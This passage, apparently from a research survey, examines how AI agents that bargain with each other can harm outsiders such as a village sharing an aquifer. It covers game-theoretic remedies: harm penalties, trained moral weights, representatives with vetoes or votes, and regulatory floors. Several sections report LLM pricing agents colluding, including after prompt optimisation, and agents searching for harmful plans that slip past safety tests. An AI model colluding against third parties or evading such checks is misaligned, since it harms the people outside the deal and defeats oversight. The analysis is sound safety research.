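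where $C_i$ is the player's own cost and $C$ is the cost to all players together.

In one of their examples, players choose between two facilities and split the cost of whichever they use. Suppose there are ten players and the facilities cost 20 and 1. If all ten use the expensive facility, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheap one and pay 1, but the other nine would still have to cover the full 20, so the total cost would rise to 21. For an altruistic player with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the 1 it saves and the 1 it adds to the total cancel out, so it has no reason to switch.

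Ten selfish players would abandon any shared facility that cost more than 10, and altruism doubles that limit. By talking to each other, the altruistic players could still agree to switch together, which would cut each player's cost to 0.1. The expensive outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

Chen and colleagues measure such losses by the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In games of this kind with $n$ players, its upper limit is $n/(1-\alpha)$, which grows with altruism. In games where delays grow in proportion to the number of users, the limit rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. But if all players have the same options and each uses only one resource, the limit falls from 4/3 to 1, as long as nobody randomises. Altruism also lowers the upper limit on the cost of the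 best equilibrium in the facility game. With ten players, that limit is 2.93 times the minimum cost if the players are selfish and 1.96 times if $\alpha$ is one half.

A mixture of altruistic and selfish players can be especially bad. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, finds that when altruistic and selfish drivers share a road network, the worst-case damage from altruism is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as that share approaches zero or 100%. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that even a few altruists are sure to help if every driver can use every route and no part of the network can produce Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everybody down.

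These results concern harm to other players, but a caring agent can also make things worse for an outsider. Suppose companies A and B each earn 2 from an aquifer, and B is considering pumping extra water. If only B pumps extra, A gets 1, B gets 3 and the village loses 40. If A responds by pumping extra too, each company gets 1.5 and the village loses 100. A selfish agent for A would respond, because 1.5 is more than 1. B knows this, so it doesn't pump extra.

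If A's agent gives the village a weight of 0.02, responding would gain the agent 0.5 but add 60 to the village's loss, which the agent counts as a loss of 1.2. It therefore does not respond, so B pumps, and the village loses 40 because A's agent gives it weight. Giving B's agent a weight above 0.025 on the village would solve the problem.

### Estimating harm without asking the outsiders

All these calculations assume that the agent has a figure for the village's loss. The villagers may not be able to supply one, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate harm from what the agent already knows.

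Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid describing the harm at all. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a list of other goals it might have had and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In state $s$, the reward for action $a$ becomes

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

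Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn from goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Damage such as breaking a vase or spilling paint should interfere with many goals at once, so even a random list of goals should reveal it.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five *gridworlds*, small simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In different grids, the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. In the fifth, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and could then put it back to be destroyed. An ordinary learning agent did damage in three of the five grids. An agent that used the penalty and could plan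 ahead got the best possible result in all five, although its other goals were random. But a simpler version without planning never reached its goal when $\lambda$ was above 1, because reaching it ended the run and removed the chance to pursue anything else.

The penalty measures changes in what the agent itself can do, so it reflects harm to people only indirectly. If the water agent's other goals concern pipes and prices, it could drain the village's wells with little penalty. An agent that needed the aquifer next year would face a large penalty for draining it, even if nobody drank from it.

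The agents can also miss the harm a joint plan does, because each compares acting with doing nothing while taking the other's behaviour as given. If each expects the other to hold back, and extracting alone takes no water from the village, neither finds any harm to the village in its own half of the plan.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look at what others can achieve instead. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

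$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a guess at how well somebody else could do from the state the agent leaves behind, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient", which plays the role of $w$.

The main test was Craft-World, a Minecraft-inspired grid where two agents need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. When both acted at once, returning the key left the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90. The first agent kept the key if its caring coefficient was below about 0.011 and returned it above that, which matches the threshold condition given earlier (1/90 is about 0.011). At a coefficient above 1, the first agent waited for the second to finish, which only shifted the loss from one agent to the other.

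Another example shows the risk of giving one party too much weight. An agent can reach an exit faster by crossing a garden, which upsets its owner. If the agent gives the owner a coefficient of 1, it walks round the garden, but if the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how an agent would get realistic guesses about other people's welfare, or how to compare gains that different people measure on different scales. In the Craft-World tests, the second agent either started after the first had finished or followed a fixed routine. The two never chose a plan together, so the tests provide no evidence about coalitions. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) suggests a shortcut where the agent projects its own rewards onto others. This works if both want similar things,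 but an agent that pumps water and never needs to drink would see no loss to a village left without water.

More recent work has found better ways to set penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee is useful for frequent, recoverable mistakes but gives little protection against a loss that can happen only once.

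In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that a penalty for harming absent teams reduced the share of harmful favours among AI agents from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, while feedback that traced the damage to particular changes reduced it to 20.7 percent. The agents always had a safe way to help, so much of the remaining harm may have come from their failure to foresee the damage, which giving outsiders more weight would not have fixed.

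### Instilling the weights

Designers can write a weight for outsiders directly into a gridworld agent's reward, but not into a language model, whose goals come from training and instructions. The experiments described earlier suggest that both people and models often ignore outsiders.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to train such weights into GPT-4o. They calculated the best choices in simple two-player games for a self-interested player and for a moral one, who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then trained one copy of the model on each set of answers. From the copies' later choices, they estimated the weight that each put on this moral consideration:

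| | Estimated moral weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trained to be self-interested | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Trained to be moral | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Training clearly changed the model, but not precisely. Training for self-interest should have lowered the moral weight, yet the estimate rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that the games may not measure this weight well or that the training data were too limited. The weight is not on the same scale as $w$, but errors this large suggest that it could be hard to get a weight above 0.01 and be sure of it.

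When Lu and colleagues had the models set prices as competing sellers, the moral model charged the least. It priced well below the one-off equilibrium when the instructions encouraged competition, but still above the competitive price when the instructions invited collusion. The low prices are welcome but puzzling, because a seller who charged what it would want both sellers to charge would keep its price high. The training games contained no buyers, so it is unclear whether the model had learned to care about buyers or would care about them in another market.

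Instructing agents is easier than training them, but it can backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes two copies of a small DeepSeek model that sold to the same simulated buyers as in Calvano and colleagues' study. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90, which would reduce the buyers' surplus by about a third. The sellers' profits also fell, so the model seems to have priced badly rather than pursued profit more aggressively. An instruction to minimise prices brought them down to 1.32, below the one-off equilibrium of 1.47. The paper reports that GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, responded better to instructions not to collude.

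Even a capable model may follow the words of an instruction without caring about the people the instruction is meant to protect. Zeng and Rudzicz found that refusals depended on how an offer was worded, which would not happen if an agent gave others' losses a stable weight.

Owners can also weaken an agent's concern for outsiders without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatically refining pricing agents' instructions led them to collude stably, including in markets they had not seen. A company that repeatedly rewrote its agent's instructions to raise profits could similarly end up removing a sentence about sparing the village, since every version without it would earn more.

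## Giving outsiders a representative with a vote or a veto

A water company can remove the village from its own agent's goals, but it has less control over somebody who doesn't work for it. The village could therefore have a *representative*, a person or system that acts for it when the agents decide. The representative needs some power over the result, because adding a player who can't act doesn't change which outcomes are stable. A veto may be enough, depending on when the representative can use it and what happens afterwards.

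### The timing of a veto

Suppose the village has hired the engineer from the earlier example, who can cut the power to the pumps. With the power off, neither company can pump and each agent gets 0. The village keeps its water but loses 1, because its own lights go out too. This is the *default outcome*, meaning what happens if the representative blocks the agents' plan.

If the engineer has to choose at the same moment as the agents, without seeing what they do, the game has no strong equilibrium:

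- If both agents restrain and the power is on, they gain by switching to extraction together. The test holds the engineer's choice fixed, and that choice is to leave the power on.
- If both extract and the power is on, the engineer gains by cutting it, since the village then loses 1 instead of 100.
- If the agents choose differently and the power is on, either agent gains by matching the other.
- If the power is off, all three gain by moving together to restraint with the power on.

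One of these outcomes does pass the coalition-proof test. In it, both agents extract and the power stays off. The village is safe, but all three parties are worse off than they would be under restraint.

Now suppose the engineer reads the meters before deciding. The engineer's strategy is then a rule to cut the power if both agents extract and otherwise leave it on. When the agents consider a joint deviation, the test holds this rule fixed, rather than a choice to leave the power on. Joint extraction would earn them 0 each instead of the 2 they get from restraint, so restraint is a strong equilibrium. The agents also have reason to believe the threat, because the village loses 1 if the power is cut but avoids a loss of 100.

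An engineer who can't watch the meters could publish the rule and install a relay that trips when both pumps run at full power. The agents have to know about the relay, or they will extract anyway and the lights will go out. Neither version is subject to the limit on voluntary schemes, because the agents can't opt out of a power cut.

The veto must also come before the damage, because an engineer who learns about the extraction only when a well runs dry is too late to save the water. Software agents can make a deal and carry it out faster than a person can read a meter, so a human representative would need either an automatic rule or a compulsory delay between the agents' decision and its effects.

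### What happens after a veto

A representative who cares only about the village will block a plan if the default outcome is better for the village. If a power cut also shut the village hospital and left the village 150 worse off, the engineer would let the agents extract, and the agents would know it. A company could therefore weaken the veto without changing the engineer's powers, by making the village more dependent on the company's pumps.

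The default outcome also affects how often the agents test the engineer's attention. Suppose the engineer overlooks joint extraction with probability $q$, and the default gives each agent $d$. An attempt is then worth

$$3q + d(1-q)$$

to each agent, compared with 2 from restraint. If $d$ is 0, they will try it only if $q$ is above two thirds. If a veto merely sent them back to restraint, $d$ would be 2, and any chance of a mistake would make the attempt worthwhile. A default that hurts the agents therefore protects the village better, although it also makes every mistaken veto more expensive.

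A veto helps whoever prefers the default. If the companies are already extracting and the representative can block only changes, the veto does not help the village. The village would be better off with a permit that expired every year unless the representative renewed it.

Even a well-designed veto can be wasteful. Suppose the agents find a plan that earns each company 50 more than restraint but leaves the village 2 worse off. A representative who considers only the village will block it, so the companies forgo 100 to spare the village a loss of 2. If the companies can pay the village, they will buy its consent, but otherwise the plan stays blocked. The waste grows with the number of people who hold a veto. If 20 representatives each have an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a plan, it goes ahead only 36 percent of the time.

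### Voting on a level of safety

A vote gives the representative some influence without the power to block every decision. But if the only options are restraint and extraction, the two agents outvote the representative. With three votes instead of one, the representative would always win. Compromise is possible only with more than two options.

Suppose the two agents and the representative vote on how much of the aquifer to keep in reserve, on a scale from 0 to 10. Agent 1 prefers 2, agent 2 prefers 3, and the representative prefers 9. If they adopt the average of the votes, the level is 4.67, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Agent 1, for example, could bring it down to 4 by voting 0. If they adopt the median, the middle vote, the level is 3, and no one can gain by exaggerating.

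The median can favour outsiders if the rules add fixed votes that nobody casts. With two extra votes at 8, the ballots are 2, 3, 8, 8 and 9, so the median rises to 8. This rule gives 8 if the three real votes lie on both sides of 8, and otherwise gives the real vote closest to 8. The fixed votes strengthen the representative's vote but can't replace it, because if all three voters wanted levels between 2 and 4, the result would be at most 4.

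Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules of this kind. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Moulin assumed that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. If voters report only their favourite level, the strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike and are efficient for them are exactly those that take the median of the real votes and some fixed votes. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call the fixed votes "phantom voters".

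Groups can't manipulate a median to benefit all their members either. Suppose some voters who had voted honestly change their ballots and the result falls. At least one of them must have moved their ballot from at or above the old result to below it. That voter's favourite level was at or above the old result, so the fall makes them worse off. The same argument applies if the result rises. Honest voting is therefore a strong equilibrium of the voting game.

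These guarantees depend on the shape of the preferences. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if voters may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win, then the only strategy-proof rule is to let one voter decide. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains that excluding some preferences can remove the situations in which a voter gains by lying. Suppose agent 2's equipment works well only with a nearly empty or nearly full reserve, so the agent likes 0 best but prefers 9 to 2. If the other two agents vote 2 and 9 under the plain median, an honest vote of 0 gives 2, but a vote of 10 gives 9, which agent 2 prefers.

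Some harms suit a different rule. When the companies decide where along a road to drill, each may want the well near its own pipes, while each hamlet wants it as far away as possible. The hamlets' preferences are *single-dipped*, with one worst point instead of one best point. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) shows that every strategy-proof rule for such a mixture has two steps. First, the votes of those with a favourite point narrow the choice to at most two sites. If two remain, the votes of those with a worst point complete the decision. Groups can't manipulate these rules either. But the hamlets have a say only if the first step leaves two sites, and both may be bad for them.

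Strategy-proofness removes the incentive to lie on the ballot, but it doesn't make anyone obey the result. Both water agents prefer a reserve of 3 to one of 8, and they control the pumps, so they could vote honestly, lose, and then agree to ignore the result.

### Experiments with binding votes

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested median voting in a game where current players could harm later ones. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

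When people chose individually, 68 percent took no more than a fair share of 10 units. But in most groups, a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted until the fourth. When Hauser and colleagues had other groups vote and gave every member the median vote, all 20 pools survived for as long as the games lasted.

Voting helps so much because a group is far more likely to have a fair majority than to have no unfair members. If each person is fair with probability 0.68, independently of the others, a group of five has no unfair member only 15 percent of the time, but it has a fair majority 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of fair choices to 88 percent, which increases the chance of a fair majority to almost 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise in fair choices to people who are willing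 to hold back only if the rest of their group does too.

The vote preserved most pools only when it bound everyone. In one version, it bound three members, and the other two could take whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues estimated how long pools would last by repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the participants' decisions. After 15 generations, an estimated 84 percent of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three members.

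The later groups in this experiment had no representative and were protected because a majority of the players cared about them. If only 32 percent of people had been fair, a fair majority would have formed 19 percent of the time, and the median vote would have emptied most pools. Two water agents that gave the village no weight would both vote to extract.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 415 people. The pool refilled if a group took 40 units or fewer. Half the participants knew this limit, and the others knew only that it was between 30 and 50. The table shows how often groups left enough for the pool to refill.

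| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual choice** | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| **Median vote** | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Balmford and colleagues also used resampling to separate the effect of the median rule from the effect of voting on people's behaviour. With a known limit, 19 percent of simulated groups saved the pool when members chose individually. Applying the median rule to the same choices raised this to 33 percent, and using the choices of people who knew they were voting raised it to 90 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from people asking for less. An AI agent with fixed goals might not ask for less, which would leave only the smaller effect of the median rule. The replication is not independent, since Hauser worked on both studies, and it included only 40 pools.

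Balmford and colleagues mention earlier research in which electing representatives reduced cooperation. If today's players choose the representative, they can choose someone who will take more for them, so outsiders need a representative the players don't choose.

### A speaker with no extra power

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested a representative with no formal power. Groups of three Japanese students had ten minutes to agree on one of two sums to divide among themselves, initially 3,600 or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group. In some sessions, one of the three had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups but was still paid from the current group's money.

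Of the 35 groups with a speaker, 21 (60 percent) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 percent). The speakers also seem to have persuaded their fellow members, 54 percent of whom favoured the sustainable option by the end of the discussion, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without a speaker.

The groups were not fully independent, because each could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains of five groups each. But the pattern also holds when we compare whole chains. All seven chains with a speaker chose the sustainable option at least twice, compared with only two of the five chains without one.

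A questionnaire classified some students as *prosocial*, meaning they tended to care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. The speaker made little difference in groups whose three members were all prosocial. In the other groups, the sustainable option won in 13 of 21 cases with a speaker and in none of 9 without one. The speaker therefore helped most where a vote like Hauser and colleagues' would have been least reliable. These numbers are small, though, and even people who score as selfish may feel embarrassed to take money from someone whose advocate is sitting opposite them.

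Kamijo and colleagues warn that the Japanese students in their experiment may have felt pressure to do what the professors running it seemed to want. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, whereas nobody can meet people who will be born in a century. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* used a version of the game with one person per generation, and taking future generations' point of view still helped, although there was nobody in the group to persuade.

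Formal power can weaken this moral pressure. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), two members of a three-person group voted on how to split money with the third, who had no vote. They could give everyone 500 yen, or take 600 each and leave the third person 300. In some sessions, one voter had two ballots. When nobody explained the second ballot, the person with one ballot was less likely to vote for the equal split than when both voters had one. This difference disappeared when the experimenters explained that the second ballot was for the future generation. The researchers suggest that an unexplained advantage felt unfair and led people to vote more selfishly.

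### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

Wales has had a public office for future people since it passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. According to *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Welsh parliament's page on its review of the law, the Act requires public bodies to set and publish objectives that serve seven national goals. The Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General oversee the public bodies' work (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*).

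The Commissioner can advise and recommend but has no veto, so the office is closer to Kamijo's speaker than to the engineer with a switch. Mick Antoniw, a former minister who had helped to scrutinise the bill, told a parliamentary committee that the Commissioner had few if any powers to hold public bodies to account. According to Cwmbran Life, he thought it had been a mistake not to give the law "proper teeth" and warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

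The Commissioner also depends on the government. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* lets Welsh ministers dismiss a Commissioner whom they consider unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job. Ministers cannot dismiss a Commissioner at will, but they judge whether these grounds apply, and the Commissioner is supposed to question their government's decisions.

The committee published its review in March 2026. According to Business News Wales' *People of Wales Must Help Shape Next Chapter of Future Generations Act* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales welcomed the report, which came from members of four parties. In May, the Commissioner proposed new ways for parliament to plan for the long term in *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026). The office has therefore kept the subject on the political agenda for a decade. Its effect on decisions is harder to measure,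 because we can't observe what would have been decided without a Commissioner.

### Who should have a representative

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories conflate the question of who chooses a society's principles with the question of whom those principles are for. If the people who choose are roughly equal in power and bargain for mutual advantage, they have no reason to include anyone who can neither help nor threaten them. Nussbaum was concerned with people with severe disabilities, people in poorer countries, and animals. The village is in the same position because the agents' bargain includes only those who can affect the agents' payoffs. Separating the two questions allows a trustee to take part in the choice on behalf of someone who cannot.

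The village has a claim to representation under the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). A rival principle gives a vote only to those who are subject to the law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that this rival works best as part of the all-affected principle and needs the wider principle to supplement it. The choice between them matters here because the agents' contract places no duties on the villagers but could drain their wells.

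It is harder to say who is affected. The decision seems to affect the village only if the agents choose extraction, since the village loses nothing under restraint. If people had a vote only when the decision actually harmed them, the village would get its vote after it had lost its water. Who is affected also depends on what is decided, which can depend on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* for including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, but this could give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. In practice, some institution has to decide whom to include, and it can leave people out.

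In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Torbjörn Tännsjö takes a much narrower view of who must be included. He argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the principle doesn't require us to include them. One common reason for thinking so is that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A child born in the dry village might never have existed if the aquifer had stayed full, and so can't complain of being worse off. This argument challenges the claim of particular future individuals to a vote, but it is a weaker objection to appointing someone to keep the village fit to live in, whoever lives there.

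Those who qualify may not deserve equal votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting votes in proportion to what people have at stake. In the extraction example, each agent has 1 at stake and the village has 100, so the village would have 100 of the 102 votes. In the earlier plan that earned each agent 50 and cost the village 2, the agents would win by 100 votes to 2. With two options, such a vote always picks the one with the larger total payoff, which prevents wasteful vetoes. But voters then gain by exaggerating their stakes. A median avoids this problem only because it ignores how strongly people feel.

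Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, under which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. Suppose there are ten decisions and each party has ten votes. If the two agents spread their votes evenly, the village can put all its votes on the water and win by 10 to 2. But if the agents also put all their votes on the water, they win by 20 to 10. The proposal protects a minority with one overriding concern as long as its opponents have other priorities.

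### Mistakes and capture

A representative can also misjudge the harm. Suppose each representative misses a harmful plan 20 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10 percent of the time. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that the representatives' mistakes are independent.

| | Misses a harmful plan | Blocks a harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| **One representative with a veto** | 20% | 10% |
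| **Three, any of whom can block** | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| **Three, two of whom must agree to block** | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The best arrangement depends on the stakes. Suppose half the plans are harmful, letting a harmful plan through causes a loss of 100, and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 2. The average loss per plan is then about 10.1 with one representative, 0.7 if any of three can block, and 5.2 if two of the three must agree to block. If letting a harmful plan through also causes a loss of only 2, requiring two to agree is best. It therefore makes sense to give each representative a veto over possible catastrophes and to decide smaller matters by majority.

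The players may also win over the representative, which is known as *capture*. In the voting example, a captured representative who voted 3 instead of 9 would bring the reserve down from 8 to 3, even with the two fixed votes at 8. Four fixed votes at 8 would outnumber the three real ones, so the level would stay at 8 however those three voted. This would keep capture from changing the level, but it would also keep anyone from correcting it if 8 turned out to be wrong.

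The players can't bribe a representative who wants nothing from them, but they may be able to influence who is appointed, the representative's budget or the information the representative receives. If the companies run the only water gauges, the engineer will block extraction only when the companies report it. Honest representatives can mislead others too. An engineer who hopes for a larger budget might exaggerate every risk, and one who wants to seem reasonable might let some harmful plans pass.

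### AI systems as representatives

An AI representative could watch every transaction and speak for people who can't afford a lawyer or haven't been born. It would first need some idea of what they want. Seth Baum (2020) divides the design of AI systems that follow society's values into three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Society has no single view for the AI to discover, so the designers have to make these choices.

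Each of them could change the representative's vote. Suppose the companies offer each of the village's 100 present residents 1 in exchange for the water, and 300 future residents would each lose 2. A representative that counts only present residents would accept, for a gain of 100, but one that counts everybody equally would refuse, because the net loss would be 500. It is also difficult to measure what future residents would want, because the system can't ask them and has to guess from what people want now.

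*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Baum and Slavkovik, distinguishes two kinds of aggregation in the design of AI systems. *Social* aggregation combines the views of different people, and work on value alignment tends to use it to handle conflicting values and moral uncertainty. *Moral* aggregation, more typical of work on machine ethics, weighs different values against one another and allows for uncertainty about the facts. Suppose 60 percent of villagers support a plan. A representative that follows the majority would approve it. But if the representative is 60 percent confident that the plan is harmless and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will ruin the wells, it should probably refuse. A system that treats both cases as 60 percent approval will get one of them wrong.

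People with a stake in the result can also manipulate what the AI representative takes to be society's view. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum notes that they could even change who makes up society, for instance through fertility policy or, at worst, genocide. A water company could more easily distort the representative's view of society by paying for a survey that leaves out the households with the shallowest wells.

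An AI representative that runs on the same model as the agents may overlook the same harms or side with its near-copies. Three copies of it would not achieve the low error rates in the table, just as Drexler's reviewers add little protection if they are identical. The village would do better with a model that the companies neither chose nor pay for.

The experiments with votes and speakers all used people, so they provide little evidence of how AI agents would respond to an advocate for someone absent. Researchers could add an AI speaker to Kamijo's game with two AI agents and compare the results with and without a veto. They could also have a system speak for people who are available but silent, then ask those people whether it represented them correctly. This would catch systems that misrepresent living people, but it couldn't show that a system correctly represents people who don't exist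 yet.

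## Changing which joint actions the agents can carry out

A representative has to judge each plan as it is proposed. A regulator could instead change the game in advance, by making joint extraction impossible or by giving each agent a reason to betray the other after they agree to extract.

### A floor under the outsider's losses

Suppose both companies' water passes through a valve that the regulator controls, and the valve closes whenever a joint plan would do more than 10 units of harm to the village. If both agents try to extract, they now get 0 each instead of 3. Restrain/Restrain becomes the only strong equilibrium, because it gives each agent 2, the highest payoff left in the table. Both agents could still keep trying to extract, since an agent that switches to Restrain alone also gets 0, but the village keeps its water in either case.

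In the pricing example, the same kind of rule amounts to a price cap. If it excludes every outcome in which buyers lose anything, only mutual undercutting remains. The game then has a strong equilibrium, which it lacked before.

If every possible outcome leaves the village at or above the floor, the agents cannot push it lower, no matter what they want, what they secretly agree to, or what mistakes they make. *Institutional AI* traces this approach to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. These are constraints that a designer imposes to remove bad equilibria while leaving agents free to choose among the remaining actions. Later researchers distinguish such hard constraints, which they call regimentation, from enforcement, which leaves the forbidden action possible and punishes it.

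Neither agent harms the village by extracting alone, so the regulator has to check their choices together, before they take effect. One simple device is a single key that every pump needs to run at full power. Only one agent can hold it, so joint extraction is impossible and nobody has to predict what joint extraction would do. But the key stops only the joint action its designer thought of. If the agents can also divert the stream that refills the aquifer, gaining 2.9 each while the village loses 100, diversion becomes the only strong equilibrium.

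A test that requires a minimum water level in the wells would reject the diversion, but not a plan that poisoned the water without lowering it. Agents that prefer harmful plans will also look for one that the test passes by mistake. Suppose the test has a 1 percent chance of passing any given harmful plan, independently of the others. If the agents can think of 300 harmful plans that they prefer to restraint, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one passes.

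Raising the floor to be safe can block plans that do little harm and bring large gains, because a floor doesn't depend on how much the players stand to gain. A floor of 0 would block the earlier plan in which each company gained 50 and the village lost 2. A floor of −10 allows that plan, but it also allows one in which the village loses 10 so that each company can gain an extra 0.01. Ten such plans would bring the village's loss to 100, so the floor has to apply to the village's total loss. Floors make most sense for losses that no gain to the players could justify, such as a village losing all its drinking water.

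Each company would gain 1 if the regulator left the valve open, so the two may lobby for that as they did for the extraction permit.

### A reason to betray

The regulator could leave the valve open and add a third action, Betray. An agent that betrays pretends to join the extraction and reports its partner, and the regulator then stops the partner's pumps. The betrayer gets 4, perhaps because it takes over the other company's licence, and the extractor gets 0. If both betray, each gets 1. If one betrays while the other restrains, both companies must halt during the investigation, so both get 0.

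| | Agent 2: Restrain | Agent 2: Extract | Agent 2: Betray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Restrain** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: Extract** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 (village −100) | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1: Betray** | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Extract/Extract is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because either agent can get 4 instead of 3 by betraying the other. No Nash equilibrium involves any extraction, because Betray does better than Extract if the other agent might extract or betray, and Restrain is the best reply to an agent that is sure to restrain. Three equilibria remain: both agents restrain and get 2 each, both betray and get 1 each, or each restrains with probability 1/3 and betrays otherwise, getting 2/3 on average. Mutual restraint is the best of these for both agents, so it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

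Restraint is not a strong equilibrium, and the game now has none. The pair can still move from restraint to extraction and get 3 each, which counts as a deviation under the strong test whether or not they would keep to it. Like the zero-cost promises discussed earlier, the Betray option therefore protects the village only if the agents can't bind themselves. If they could lock each other's reporting channel, they would do so and extract.

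A false report must also earn no more than 2. Otherwise, each agent would report the other even when the other had restrained, and the harmless agreement would break down instead of the harmful one.

Repeated meetings weaken the option further. Suppose the agents extract every week until one betrays the other, then return to restraint permanently. Extracting forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to each agent, where $\delta$ is the discount factor, and betraying is worth $4 + 2\delta/(1-\delta)$, so neither betrays if $\delta$ is at least one half. At $\delta = 0.99$, the reward for betrayal would have to exceed 102 to break up the arrangement. A regulator who can pay only 4 needs the agents to meet rarely, or has to ensure that a report also exposes all their past extraction.

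### Strengthening any equilibrium by adding actions

*Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) shows that a designer can do something similar in almost any game. In its first example, three pirates share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. Two pirates therefore have a reason to defect together. But if a pirate can also betray a fellow defector and take all 300 coins, neither can trust the other enough to defect together.

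Restraint among the pirates is then a *semi-strong* equilibrium, meaning that whenever a coalition has a deviation that benefits all its members, at least one of them would gain by abandoning the deviation on their own. Every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because a deviation that a single member would abandon is not self-enforcing.

Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs semi-strong by adding actions to the game. The result also covers games in which players have private information. If the players' information is independent, no other Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game gives any player a higher payoff than the chosen equilibrium does. If it is correlated, at most one player can get a higher payoff in another Nash equilibrium.

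For an equilibrium without randomising, each player needs only one new action, a report. In the extraction example, with restraint as the chosen equilibrium, it works as follows:

- An agent that reports an extractor gets 4, one more than the highest payoff in the original game. The extractor gets −1, one less than the lowest.
- An agent that reports a restrainer gets −1, and the restrainer still gets 2.
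- If both report, both get −1.

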